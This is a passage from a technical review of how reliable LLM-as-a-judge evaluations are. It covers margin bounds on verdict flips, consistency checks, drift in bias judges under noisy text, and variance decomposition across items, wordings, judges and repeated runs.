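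Let $z_j$ be the clean score of option $j$, $w$ the winning option and $\gamma$ the margin. A corruption changes each score by $\Delta_j$. The size of the total change is $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a rival option $r$ now scores at least as high as $w$.

1. The rival started at least $\gamma$ behind, so $z_w - z_r \ge \gamma$.
2. It is now level or ahead, so $z_r + \Delta_r \ge z_w + \Delta_w$. Rearranging gives $\Delta_r - \Delta_w \ge z_w - z_r \ge \gamma$.
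3. The difference $\Delta_r - \Delta_w$ can't exceed $|\Delta_r| + |\Delta_w|$.
4. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, because the right side minus the left is $(a-b)^2$. So $|\Delta_r| + |\Delta_w| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_r^2 + \Delta_w^2}$.
5. The last square root covers only two of the options, so it can't exceed $\lVert\Delta\rVert$.

Together these steps give

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

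If the clean margin is 3.0 and the scores change by a vector of size 1.5, the margin can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 1.5 = 2.12$, so the judgement can't flip. The smallest change that could close this margin lowers the winner's score by 1.5 and raises the runner-up's by 1.5. A much larger change may not cause a flip, since adding 10 to every score leaves their order as it was, so the inequality can rule out a flip but can't show that one will happen.

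Measuring $\Delta$ requires running the corrupted input, which already shows whether the label flipped. To make the result useful before that run, Kalita and Singh apply six mild changes to 1,000 unlabelled images and record $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest change in scores for each image. They then choose a threshold that about 95% of these values don't exceed. If a new image comes from the same source, the chance that its clean margin exceeds the threshold and its label still flips is at most 5%. In 84 runs, this happened to 0.02% of images on average. However, the rule is very cautious, and only 23% of images had margins above the threshold.

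### The mix of items sets the flip rate

If close calls flip most, a flip rate depends on how many items in the test set are close calls, as well as on the judge. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how often close calls flip, using GPT-4.1 to judge two models' answers to 500 prompts. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is a tie and the margin is the distance from 0. When Yorke repeated the same requests, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 43.4% of prompts with a margin of zero, but on only about 5% of those with the two largest margins. Yorke took the margins from a separate run to avoid creating a false link between small margins and flips.

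At these rates, a judge would have a flip rate of about 24% on a test set split evenly between ties and lopsided comparisons, and about 9% if only a tenth were ties. *Jagged Judges* deliberately kept only borderline items, and its tests confirmed that this raises flip rates.

Corrupted text is also most likely to change a model's answer when the model was unsure on the clean text. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, gave six language models French questions with typos, missing accents or missing apostrophes. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points at the higher of two noise levels. In all six, correct answers were most likely to become wrong in the quarter of questions where the model's top two answers had the closest probabilities on the clean text. Typed decision models also change their decisions mostly where they are unsure, but the safety judges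 that Weng and colleagues tested changed many verdicts on cases that people found clear.

When a judgement flips, the new verdict tends to be plausible. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) examined flips caused by changes in presentation on two tasks, each with three possible labels. Between 87% and 92% of flips went to whichever of the two remaining labels had more support from human annotators. Picking between those two at random would give about 50%.

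The margin predicts flips less well when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict which verdicts of four small judges would flip when the answers swapped places. They measured success with *AUROC*, here the probability that a randomly chosen flipping pair gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The margin between the scores of the two possible verdicts gave an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.74. This is likely in part because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time the judge scores the two options. The margin is then wide even if the other order would have led to different reasoning. The inequality still holds, but new reasoning can change the scores by far more than a typo would.

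### Do flips reveal errors better than low confidence does?

Close calls are wrong more often than clear ones, so a flip is a warning that the verdict may be wrong. Low confidence is also a warning, and it comes free with the clean verdict. Kalita and Singh compared the two in image classifiers, using a method they call the *Decision Consistency Framework*. It applies six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, faint blur and JPEG compression. With $S$ as the share of changes that leave the label alone, and $D$ as the average change in the classifier's confidence (the probability of its top label), the consistency score is

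$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

If the label stays the same under five of the six changes and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, $C = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.833) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.94) = 0.89$. One weakness of the formula is that a switch from "cat" at 80% to "dog" at 80% adds nothing to $D$. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions of $D$, and none changed the outcome.

AUROC is now the probability that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. These are the averages over 201 evaluations on clean images:

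| Classifiers | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (CNNs) | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| A mixed group of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

The frozen CNNs kept the weights from their original training and learned only a new final layer. For these networks, the consistency score fell short by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as much computing time to calculate.

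Whether a label flips depends on the margin on the clean image, which the evaluator already has, and on how far the corruption moves the scores. Flips can therefore add information only if the scores of wrongly labelled images move further than those of correctly labelled images with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the images into ten bands by margin and comparing images within each band. The size of the movement separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

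The consistency of a language model's answers clearly helps predict errors. On the financial questions that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova used, answers with a consistency below 0.8 had about eight times the odds of being wrong. Discarding those answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The judges that Shaik and colleagues tested gave the right first verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict didn't flip, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did.

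It is less clear whether confidence would do better there. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals on 50 hard science questions put to GPT-4.1-mini. Consistency correlated with correctness at 0.31, the model's stated confidence at 0.21, and the probability it gave to its own answer being true at 0.19. Stated confidence did best on another measure, which rewards a signal for ranking wrong answers last. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable. A consistency check also works without the model's probabilities, which some providers don't release.

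### When confidence itself misleads

Kalita and Singh found that the consistency score beat the margin on one kind of ordinary damage, added noise, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. On these noisy photographs, the classifiers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. Most of the useful information came from blurring, which partly removes the noise. If the label changes after a blur, the noise was probably responsible for the original label. On photographs that were already blurry, the consistency score did about 0.04 worse than the margin.

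Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency helps only with damage for which the user has labelled examples, and this holds for the scores they trained to combine consistency with confidence. When the training examples included every kind of damage except noise, consistency improved the results on noisy images by 0.002. But the plain consistency score needs no training, so someone who knows that the images are noisy could use it without any labels.

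Consistency was least informative on a set of retinal scans. The frozen CNNs labelled only about 63% of the scans correctly but kept more than 91% of their labels under the six changes, so many of their errors were stable. The rotation left these tiny images identical, so only five of the changes could flip a label.

Class frequencies explain part of this. In the training scans, 47.2% were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina, but the test had equal numbers of all four classes. A classifier that has rarely seen drusen gives it low scores, and one of the frozen networks recognised only 12% of the drusen scans. The standard correction adds the logarithm of each class's test frequency divided by its training frequency to that class's score:

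$$\text{drusen: } \ln\frac{0.25}{0.080} = 1.14 \qquad\qquad \text{normal: } \ln\frac{0.25}{0.472} = -0.64$$

The correction can fix the label of a drusen scan misclassified as "normal" if the margin between the two labels was less than 1.78. Across 33 runs, including some with other training methods, it raised the average share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. It also closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and the mean consistency score.

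To check that class frequencies can cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training images. The classifier then recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time but kept 82% of its labels on them when the images were altered. Correcting for the frequencies removed most of the gap that this had added between these two rates. The cause of the remaining stable errors on retinal scans is unknown. It is also less certain that the alterations preserved the scans' correct labels, because the check on altered images used a model instead of people and left out the retinal scans.

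### Opposite changes cancel in a total

A flip rate adds opposite changes together, but a total, such as the share of messages judged "biased", moves only by the difference between them. Here are three invented judges that called 900 of 1,000 clean messages neutral and 100 biased:

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Flip rate | Change in share judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 40 (4.4% of 900) | 40 (40% of 100) | 8% | 0 |
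| W | 72 (8% of 900) | 8 (8% of 100) | 8% | +6.4 points |
| X | 78 (8.7% of 900) | 2 (2% of 100) | 8% | +7.6 points |

The percentages in brackets divide each count by the number of messages whose verdict could have changed in that direction. Judge V changed 40% of its "biased" verdicts and only 4.4% of its neutral ones, even though its counts look balanced. Judge W made nine times as many changes from neutral to "biased" as from "biased" to neutral because it started with nine times as many neutral verdicts, and every verdict was equally likely to change.

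If $\pi$ is the share judged biased on clean text, $r$ the rate of change from neutral to biased and $s$ the rate from biased to neutral, the share after corruption is

$$m = \pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)\,r$$

For judge W this gives $0.1 \times 0.92 + 0.9 \times 0.08 = 16.4\%$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relation with correct labels in place of clean verdicts. The effect is extreme when one verdict is very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand breaks a rule, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other items makes about half of all flags false.

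The relation also works backwards:

$$\pi = \frac{m - r}{1 - r - s}$$

An evaluator with both clean and corrupted versions of a sample of texts could use it to estimate the rates $r$ and $s$. If those rates hold for the remaining texts, which are available only in corrupted form, the evaluator could then use this correction to estimate how the judge would have assessed their clean versions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for a judge's errors.

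Chance flips tend to cancel out in the total because two runs on identical input are interchangeable, so on average as many verdicts change one way as the other. In the test by Yorke, 105 of about 500 outcomes changed between two identical runs, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, and the overall score moved by about one point. Unlike the flip rate, the change in the total therefore doesn't need a repeat flip rate subtracted from it. But it misses a corruption that pushes some items one way and others the other.

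Yorke's largest effect was mostly a shift towards ties. When the judge had to give its verdict without reasoning, and without several of the usual instructions, the verdict became a tie on 31.4% of prompts and stopped being a tie on 6.2%. It switched from one winner to the other on only 4.0%. The score fell by about four points.

### Does noise make text look biased?

Ryu and colleagues looked for this kind of drift in judges that measure social bias. They started with 42 questions that invite a stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. They combined each question with 91 pairs of names to make 3,822 items, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote a response to each. Four judges then decided whether each response supported person A, person B or neither. The researchers counted a change from "neither" to a person as *fabricated*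 bias and the reverse as *erased* bias.

Each of the five kinds of noise had an intensity setting, and Ryu and colleagues consider 0.3 the closest to real user text. At that setting, missing punctuation altered 16% of tokens, informal spelling 25%, typos 27%, the colloquial variant 29% and the combination 47%. Flip rates ranged from 0.7% for Gemma-4-12B with missing punctuation to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B with combined noise.

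These are the results for typos. The percentages come from dividing the counts by each judge's clean verdicts of that kind:

| Judge | Neither to a person | A person to neither | Change in share judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 (11.4%) | 2 (0.1%) | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 (5.2%) | 20 (1.2%) | +2.4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 (1.4%) | 9 (0.5%) | +0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 (1.6%) | 24 (1.3%) | +0.2 points |

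The study's headline figure is that Llama fabricated 240 verdicts and erased 2, a ratio of 120. Dividing each count by the number of items that could flip that way lowers the ratio only to about 97, because Llama had nearly as many verdicts for a person as for neither. But with so few erasures, two more would halve the ratio. It can also fall while the damage grows. At the highest intensity it was 50, although fabricated verdicts outnumbered erased ones by 395, up from 238. The change in the share judged biased is a better summary than the ratio.

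The two weaker judges, Llama and Qwen, consistently fabricated more verdicts than they erased. Ryu and colleagues tried four random placements of the combined noise, and each time Llama fabricated between 253 and 288 verdicts and erased at most four. Llama fabricated more than it erased on 41 of the 42 questions and tied on the other, while Qwen fabricated more on 39. Under combined noise, neither Gemma nor GPT-5.4 had a statistically significant lean in either direction, with GPT-5.4 erasing 38 verdicts and fabricating 28.

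Dividing by eligible items matters more when comparing topics. Under combined noise, the four judges fabricated a total of 81 verdicts about socioeconomic status and 67 about ethnicity. But far fewer neutral verdicts on ethnicity could change, so its rate was higher, 7.6% against 5.2%. Religion had the highest rate, 10.2%.

### Why would the changes favour one side?

Ryu and colleagues suggest that the judge needs the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict but can single out one person from a single surviving fragment. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit two simpler ones.

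One possible explanation for the drift is that noise pushes Llama towards answering "B". Under combined noise, 393 of Llama's 471 flips ended at B, including 135 that began at A. Noise moved 23.4% of its A verdicts to B and only 4.2% of its B verdicts to A. Even on clean text, Llama chose B about twice as often as A. A judge that defaults to one answer when the text is hard to read would produce many changes from "neither" to a person and almost none in the other direction. Swapping which person is A and which is B would test this explanation, but the study didn't do this. A bias towards B would explain less of Qwen's drift, since only 54% of Qwen's flips ended at B.

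The other explanation is that the neutral verdicts in this test set were closer calls than the rest, so they would flip more often even if noise affected every passage equally. Ryu and colleagues chose Llama's responses because these were evenly split between neutral and one-sided, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured unusually ambiguous responses. They read only the judges' final answers. The three open-weight judges would also have given scores for each option, and comparing flip rates among verdicts with the same margin between those scores would show whether neutral verdicts are still more fragile.

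The direction of drift can also depend on the answer format. When *Jagged Judges* put judges under pressure to change their answers, yes-or-no verdicts tended to become stricter, while ratings on a scale tended to become more lenient. The study could not establish why.

### How far the noisy-text result reaches

Nobody checked whether the corrupted passages still had the same correct verdict. The rules aren't designed to remove or reorder content words, but a typo could turn "not" into "bot", and combined noise altered nearly half the tokens. Some of the new verdicts may therefore be reasonable readings of a damaged passage. Nobody checked whether the person chosen was the one a stereotype would target either, so "fabricated bias" means only that the judge's verdict was no longer neutral.

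The same model generated the passages and served as one of the judges. Real posts contain other kinds of errors, possibly in different places. The drift could therefore be larger or smaller on a real forum.

The study did not measure how often verdicts flip when the same comparison is repeated. The three open-weight judges ran without random sampling (*greedy decoding*), so their repeated verdicts should be almost identical. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons under greedy decoding with four small judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and no verdict changed. A true repeat flip rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result, but this is well below Llama's 10.7% flip rate under typos.

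Ryu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the provider's batch service and don't report using greedy decoding. Its judgements flipped on about 2% of items under every kind of noise. Under typos, nearly equal numbers flipped in each direction, which is what chance alone would produce. The noise may therefore have had little or no effect on its flip rate.

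## How is the total variation divided among items, wording, judges and repetition?

A flip rate compares judgements two at a time. An evaluator with scores from several judges, several wordings of the instruction and repeated runs can analyse them together and estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The standard method is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring human behaviour. It estimates a variance for each source, often converted to a percentage. These percentages are easy to misread because the same source can account for 3% of the variation in single verdicts and 92% of the uncertainty in their average.

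### The parts of one score

Suppose several judges grade many answers from 1 to 10, and one of the grades is 7.4. It might break down as follows. The average of all grades is 7.0, and this answer is 1.0 better than average. The judge is 0.5 harsher than other judges, and the wording of the instruction adds 0.2. This judge also likes this particular answer 0.4 less than its general harshness would predict, and this run happened to come out 0.1 high. For item $i$, wording $w$, judge $j$ and run $r$:

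$$Y_{iwjr} = \mu + a_i + b_w + c_j + (ab)_{iw} + (ac)_{ij} + (bc)_{wj} + e_{iwjr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the *grand mean*, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the *main effects* of item, wording and judge. The bracketed pairs are *interactions*, and $e$ is everything left over, including chance differences between runs. An interaction is the part of a score that the sum of two main effects doesn't explain. A wording that makes a judge stricter on every answer has a main effect. If it instead makes the judge stricter on medical answers and equally more lenient on legal ones, its main effect is zero and the whole change is an interaction between item and wording.

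When the effects are independent of each other, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_j^2 + \sigma_{iw}^2 + \sigma_{ij}^2 + \sigma_{wj}^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

Each term is a *variance component*. Separating them requires a *crossed* design, in which every judge grades every answer under every wording. If one judge grades a hundred answers and another grades a different hundred, a lower average from the second could mean a harsher judge or worse answers. The evaluator also needs at least two runs of each combination, or chance differences between runs can't be separated from the interactions.

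### More items or more wordings?

Most evaluators report an average, and the components show how precise it is. Take one judge that passes (1) or fails (0) each answer, with invented variances of 0.04 for items, 0.004 for wording and 0.1 for the residual, which combines the item-by-wording interaction with repetition. With $n$ items and $k$ wordings, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{n} + \frac{0.004}{k} + \frac{0.1}{nk}}$$

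| Items | Wordings | Standard error | Standard error if wording is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.012 |

Increasing the number of items tenfold, to 4,000, hardly improves the estimate, because every verdict still depends on the same wording. Adding four wordings instead halves the error with half as many verdicts.

The last column shows the result of the usual formula, which uses only the spread of verdicts across items. With one wording, a 95% confidence interval based on this formula would contain the true average over wordings about 42% of the time for 400 items and about 14% of the time for 4,000. The rate falls because adding items narrows the interval without moving it closer to the true average.

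Wording accounts for 0.004 of the total variance of 0.144 for a single verdict, or about 3%. It accounts for 92% of the variance of the average over 400 items, because averaging divides the other two components by 400 and leaves the wording component unchanged. A percentage therefore means little unless the evaluator states whether it refers to a single verdict or an average, and how many items, wordings and judges were averaged.

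### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this theory to language models under the name *total evaluation error*. Its statistical model has main effects for items, wordings, temperature and models. Here "models" means the judges, or the tested systems if there are no judges. The statistical model also includes five two-way interactions, a term for more complicated interactions and a term for repeated calls.

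Items and wordings are *random* effects because they represent a larger set to which the result should apply. Temperature and judge are *fixed* effects because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. The confidence interval still includes the differences between judges, to allow for judges outside the panel. Messing notes that the interval is too wide for someone who will always use the same panel, since it contains the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

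The decomposition relies on three assumptions:

- The wordings are *exchangeable*, so none is special and all measure the same thing. They must share the task or marking criteria, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method.
- The effects add up, and two-way interactions capture the important ways in which they combine.
- The random effects are independent and average zero.

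A test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, shows how much the share of variance due to wording depends on which wordings are treated as exchangeable. Three models answered 200 questions under four wordings, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average, and all the terms involving wording made up 2.7%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran too long and were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the wording share to 70%. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format, which is reasonable if the question is how much a harmless rewording matters. But the low share depends on which wordings are judged harmless, much as a low flip rate depends on which edits the evaluator accepts as label-preserving.

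The main test with judges used AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether replies cross safety lines. Four systems answered 36 prompts, giving 141 usable items, and three judges marked them as safe or unsafe. About 94% were safe. These are the shares of the variance of the average:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
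| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |
| Repeated calls | under 0.5% |

Terms involving the judge account for 73% of the total variation. That share stays between 68% and 83% when any one judge is left out, so a single odd judge is not responsible. Wording affects individual judges in different ways, as the wording-by-judge row shows. The wording row is close to zero because it measures only the average effect across judges.

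The wording-by-judge interaction is also larger than it looks. The shares appear to describe an average over three judges and five wordings, which divides the judge component by 3 and the interaction by 15. Multiplying by those numbers gives relative sizes of about 131 for the judge and 186 for the interaction. For an evaluator using one judge and one wording, the largest source of error would then be how that judge reacts to that wording.

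Messing's cost estimates fit this reading. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three judges and three wordings would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges with all five wordings and eight repeats would lower it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

In the safety test and another on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide as the usual ones. A third test used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the whole panel's average only 78% of the time.

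The panel's average could be wrong, so the human votes are an additional check. When judges graded each answer, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When judges chose directly between two answers, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

### Why verdicts can flip while the average stays still

Accuracy varied by 1.4 percentage points across the four MMLU wordings. Between the best and worst wordings, 1.4% to 30.8% of answers could have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The 2.7% share describes how uncertain the average is, not how many individual answers changed.

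A short calculation connects variance components to flip rates. Code a two-way verdict as 1 or 0. The squared difference between two verdicts is then 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a flip rate is an average squared difference. When one judge sees the same item under two wordings, the grand mean and the item effect are the same both times. The remaining effects vary, and each enters once for each verdict:

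$$F_{\text{wording}} = 2\,(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_{iw}^2 + \sigma_r^2) \qquad\qquad F_{\text{rep}} = 2\,\sigma_r^2$$

Here $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between repeated runs. Subtracting the repeat flip rate leaves $2(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_{iw}^2)$, which is the average symmetric excess.

In the invented example, the flip rate between two wordings would be $2 \times 0.104 = 20.8\%$, of which the main effect of wording contributes only 0.8 points. If repetition accounts for 0.02 of the residual and the item-by-wording interaction for 0.08, the repeat flip rate is 4% and wording accounts for the other 16.8 points. In an average over 400 items, however, the interaction adds only $0.08/400 = 0.0002$ to the variance.

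The interaction can dominate even when most flips go the same way. The invented judge W changed 72 of 1,000 verdicts from neutral to "biased" and 8 in the other direction, a common shift of 6.4 points in the share judged biased. The square of that shift is 0.004, or 5% of the 0.08 flip rate. The common shift matters mainly to an evaluator who reports the share judged biased, because it doesn't shrink with more messages. The 8% flip rate is more informative for the author of a single message.

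### Judges that differ in severity

*Severity* is a judge's tendency to give low or high scores to everything. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1000. The components for a single score were:

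| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay interaction | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Judge-by-topic interaction | 245 | 1.0% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

These shares can't be compared directly with those from AILuminate, which describe an average over many items.

The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the harshest 189 points below, a range of 219 points. The judges' correlations with the human scores were still all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge subtracts the same amount from every essay's score.

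Whether severity counts as error depends on what the scores are for. If one judge ranks essays on the same topic, severity affects them all equally and cancels out. The share of variance due to the essays is then $13{,}716/(13{,}716 + 3{,}471 + 1{,}877) = 72\%$. If there is a pass mark, a harsh judge fails more students. Severity and the judge-by-topic interaction then belong in the denominator too, and the share falls to 59%. Generalizability theory calls ranking a *relative* decision and passing or failing an *absolute* one.

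The three judge terms and repetition add up to a variance of 9,641, or a standard deviation of about 98 points for one score. Averaging unlimited repeat scores from the same judge would lower this only to 88. Averaging one score from each of the twelve judges would lower it to 28, but that figure only measures deviation from the average of judges like these.

Much of the repetition variance also came from the temperature setting. Sunkavalli ran the judges at temperature 0.7 and found that 38% to 100% of this variance, depending on the judge, disappeared at temperature zero. Average severity changed little, by at most 9 points.

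An evaluator can correct for a judge's severity by subtracting the average difference between its scores and human scores. Estimating that difference from 100 essays reduced the judges' typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, but the correction couldn't remove disagreements about particular essays. The correction may also depend on how the criteria are worded, which this decomposition leaves out because the main data used only one version in each language. Rewording the criteria in Portuguese barely changed the judges' order from lenient to harsh (a rank correlation of 0.89). In English, with a different set of essays, the correlation was only 0.56.

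### Are the questions part of the error?

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions. Only repetition adds error to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed, while the choice of questions also adds error to an estimate of generalized accuracy. The distinction applies to any average score. Their work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used 22 models and three benchmarks.

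The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, publishes intervals that account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. In Messing's analysis, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs once they also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs each model.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score in a similar way. With $A$ as the score and $x$ as the question:

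$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

*Data variance* comes from some questions being harder than others. *Prediction variance* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question.

A model that always gets the same 83% of questions right would have the same total variance as one with an 83% chance on every question, $0.83 \times 0.17 = 0.141$. All of it would be data variance for the first model and prediction variance for the second. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, gives a less extreme example from real models. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent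 on each question, but their performance varied more between questions.

Wang mostly compares pairs of models on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers. In a comparison of two training runs on software-repair tasks, it was about one sixth as large. This seems to be the opposite of Messing's MMLU result, where questions were the main source of variance and repetition contributed little. The designs probably explain the difference, because subtracting one model's score from another's removes the difficulty they share, whereas Messing analysed average scores, after eight repeats of short multiple-choice answers.

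The same reasoning applies to one judge's verdicts before and after the inputs are corrupted. Comparing them on the same items removes most of the variation between items, so the evaluator may gain more from repeated runs than from extra items. In the software example, averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter.

### Reliability as a ratio

The *intraclass correlation* condenses a set of components into one number, the share of variance that comes from differences between the items:

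$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{residual}}^2}$$

Yagubyan calculated it from 50 repeated grades of each answer and got 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. With both judges combined, 55.3% of the variance was between questions and 44.7% within them, which Yagubyan describes as nearly as much noise as signal.

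That comparison depends heavily on the answers. They were all good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little in quality. The variance within questions was 0.359, a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which implies a variance of about 0.44 between questions. If the standard deviation between questions had been twice as large and the noise had stayed the same, the between-question share would have been about 83%. The within-question standard deviation of 0.6 points is therefore more informative about the judges than the between-question share. A judge that always rewards length also increases that share whenever the answers differ in length, so the share doesn't measure quality alone.

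All 50 grades used the same wording, so the ratio also leaves out sensitivity to wording. In a separate test of pairwise choices, Yagubyan replaced the instruction with one intended to mean the same, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance. The new instruction included step-by-step directions, so it might not meet Messing's requirement that the amount of reasoning stay the same.

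Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do vary the prompt. *Item response theory* comes from exams, where it relates a student's unseen ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. In this study, the text under judgement takes the student's place and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. The probability that text $j$ gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

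$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)}$$

The text's quality, $\theta_j$, is the same for every prompt. Each prompt has its own $\alpha_p$, which determines how sharply ratings respond to quality, and its own set of thresholds. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a rating of $k or more$ has a 50% probability. If a typo makes the judge harsher, the thresholds rise. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges on the original prompt and on versions with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms.

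Choi and colleagues summarise each judge with two numbers. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't due to uncertainty about those estimates. *Prompt consistency* is based on how much the estimated quality varies among texts with the same rating, and how far this figure differs between prompts. Despite the name, lower values are better, and they consider anything under 0.1 acceptable.

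When the judges rated generated images, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96) but prompt consistency was poor (0.16 to 1.32). The judges seemed to tell good images from bad ones with any given prompt, but the meaning of each rating changed between prompts.

Prompt consistency can miss large changes in verdicts. If typos lower every rating by one point and no rating reaches the end of the scale, texts that shared a rating before still share one. The measure is then zero, its best value, even though every rating changed. The change would be visible only in the thresholds.

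Marginal reliability depends on the rating scale as well as the judge. When the same judges rated the naturalness of dialogue, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale.

The studies divide their scores into signal and error for different purposes:

| Study | Signal | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Messing | average over possible items and wordings | choice of items, wordings and judges; repetition |
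| Sunkavalli | differences between essays | severity, judge-by-essay disagreement, repetition |
| Keller and colleagues | accuracy on this test, or on all similar questions | repetition; for similar questions, also the choice of questions |
| Wang | average difference between two models | choice of questions, varying answers |
| Yagubyan | differences between answers | differences between runs |
| Choi and colleagues | quality estimated from all prompt versions | uncertainty in that estimate; prompt effects separately |

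### Biases that no component reveals

If all judges are too harsh by the same amount, the grand mean falls and no variance component changes. Sunkavalli's results on English essays are close to this case. On all four sets of essays, each of the eleven judges gave lower average scores than two trained human raters. On one set, marked from 1 to 6, the judges' averages were too low by 9% to 42% of the scale, while the two humans differed by less than 1%. The judge component reflects only the spread between 9% and 42%. Averaging all eleven judges would give a steady score about 1.2 points below the human one.

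A shared bias can also vary by item, for example if all judges favour long answers. It then becomes part of the item component, as do stable errors, and most of these analyses treat that component as signal.

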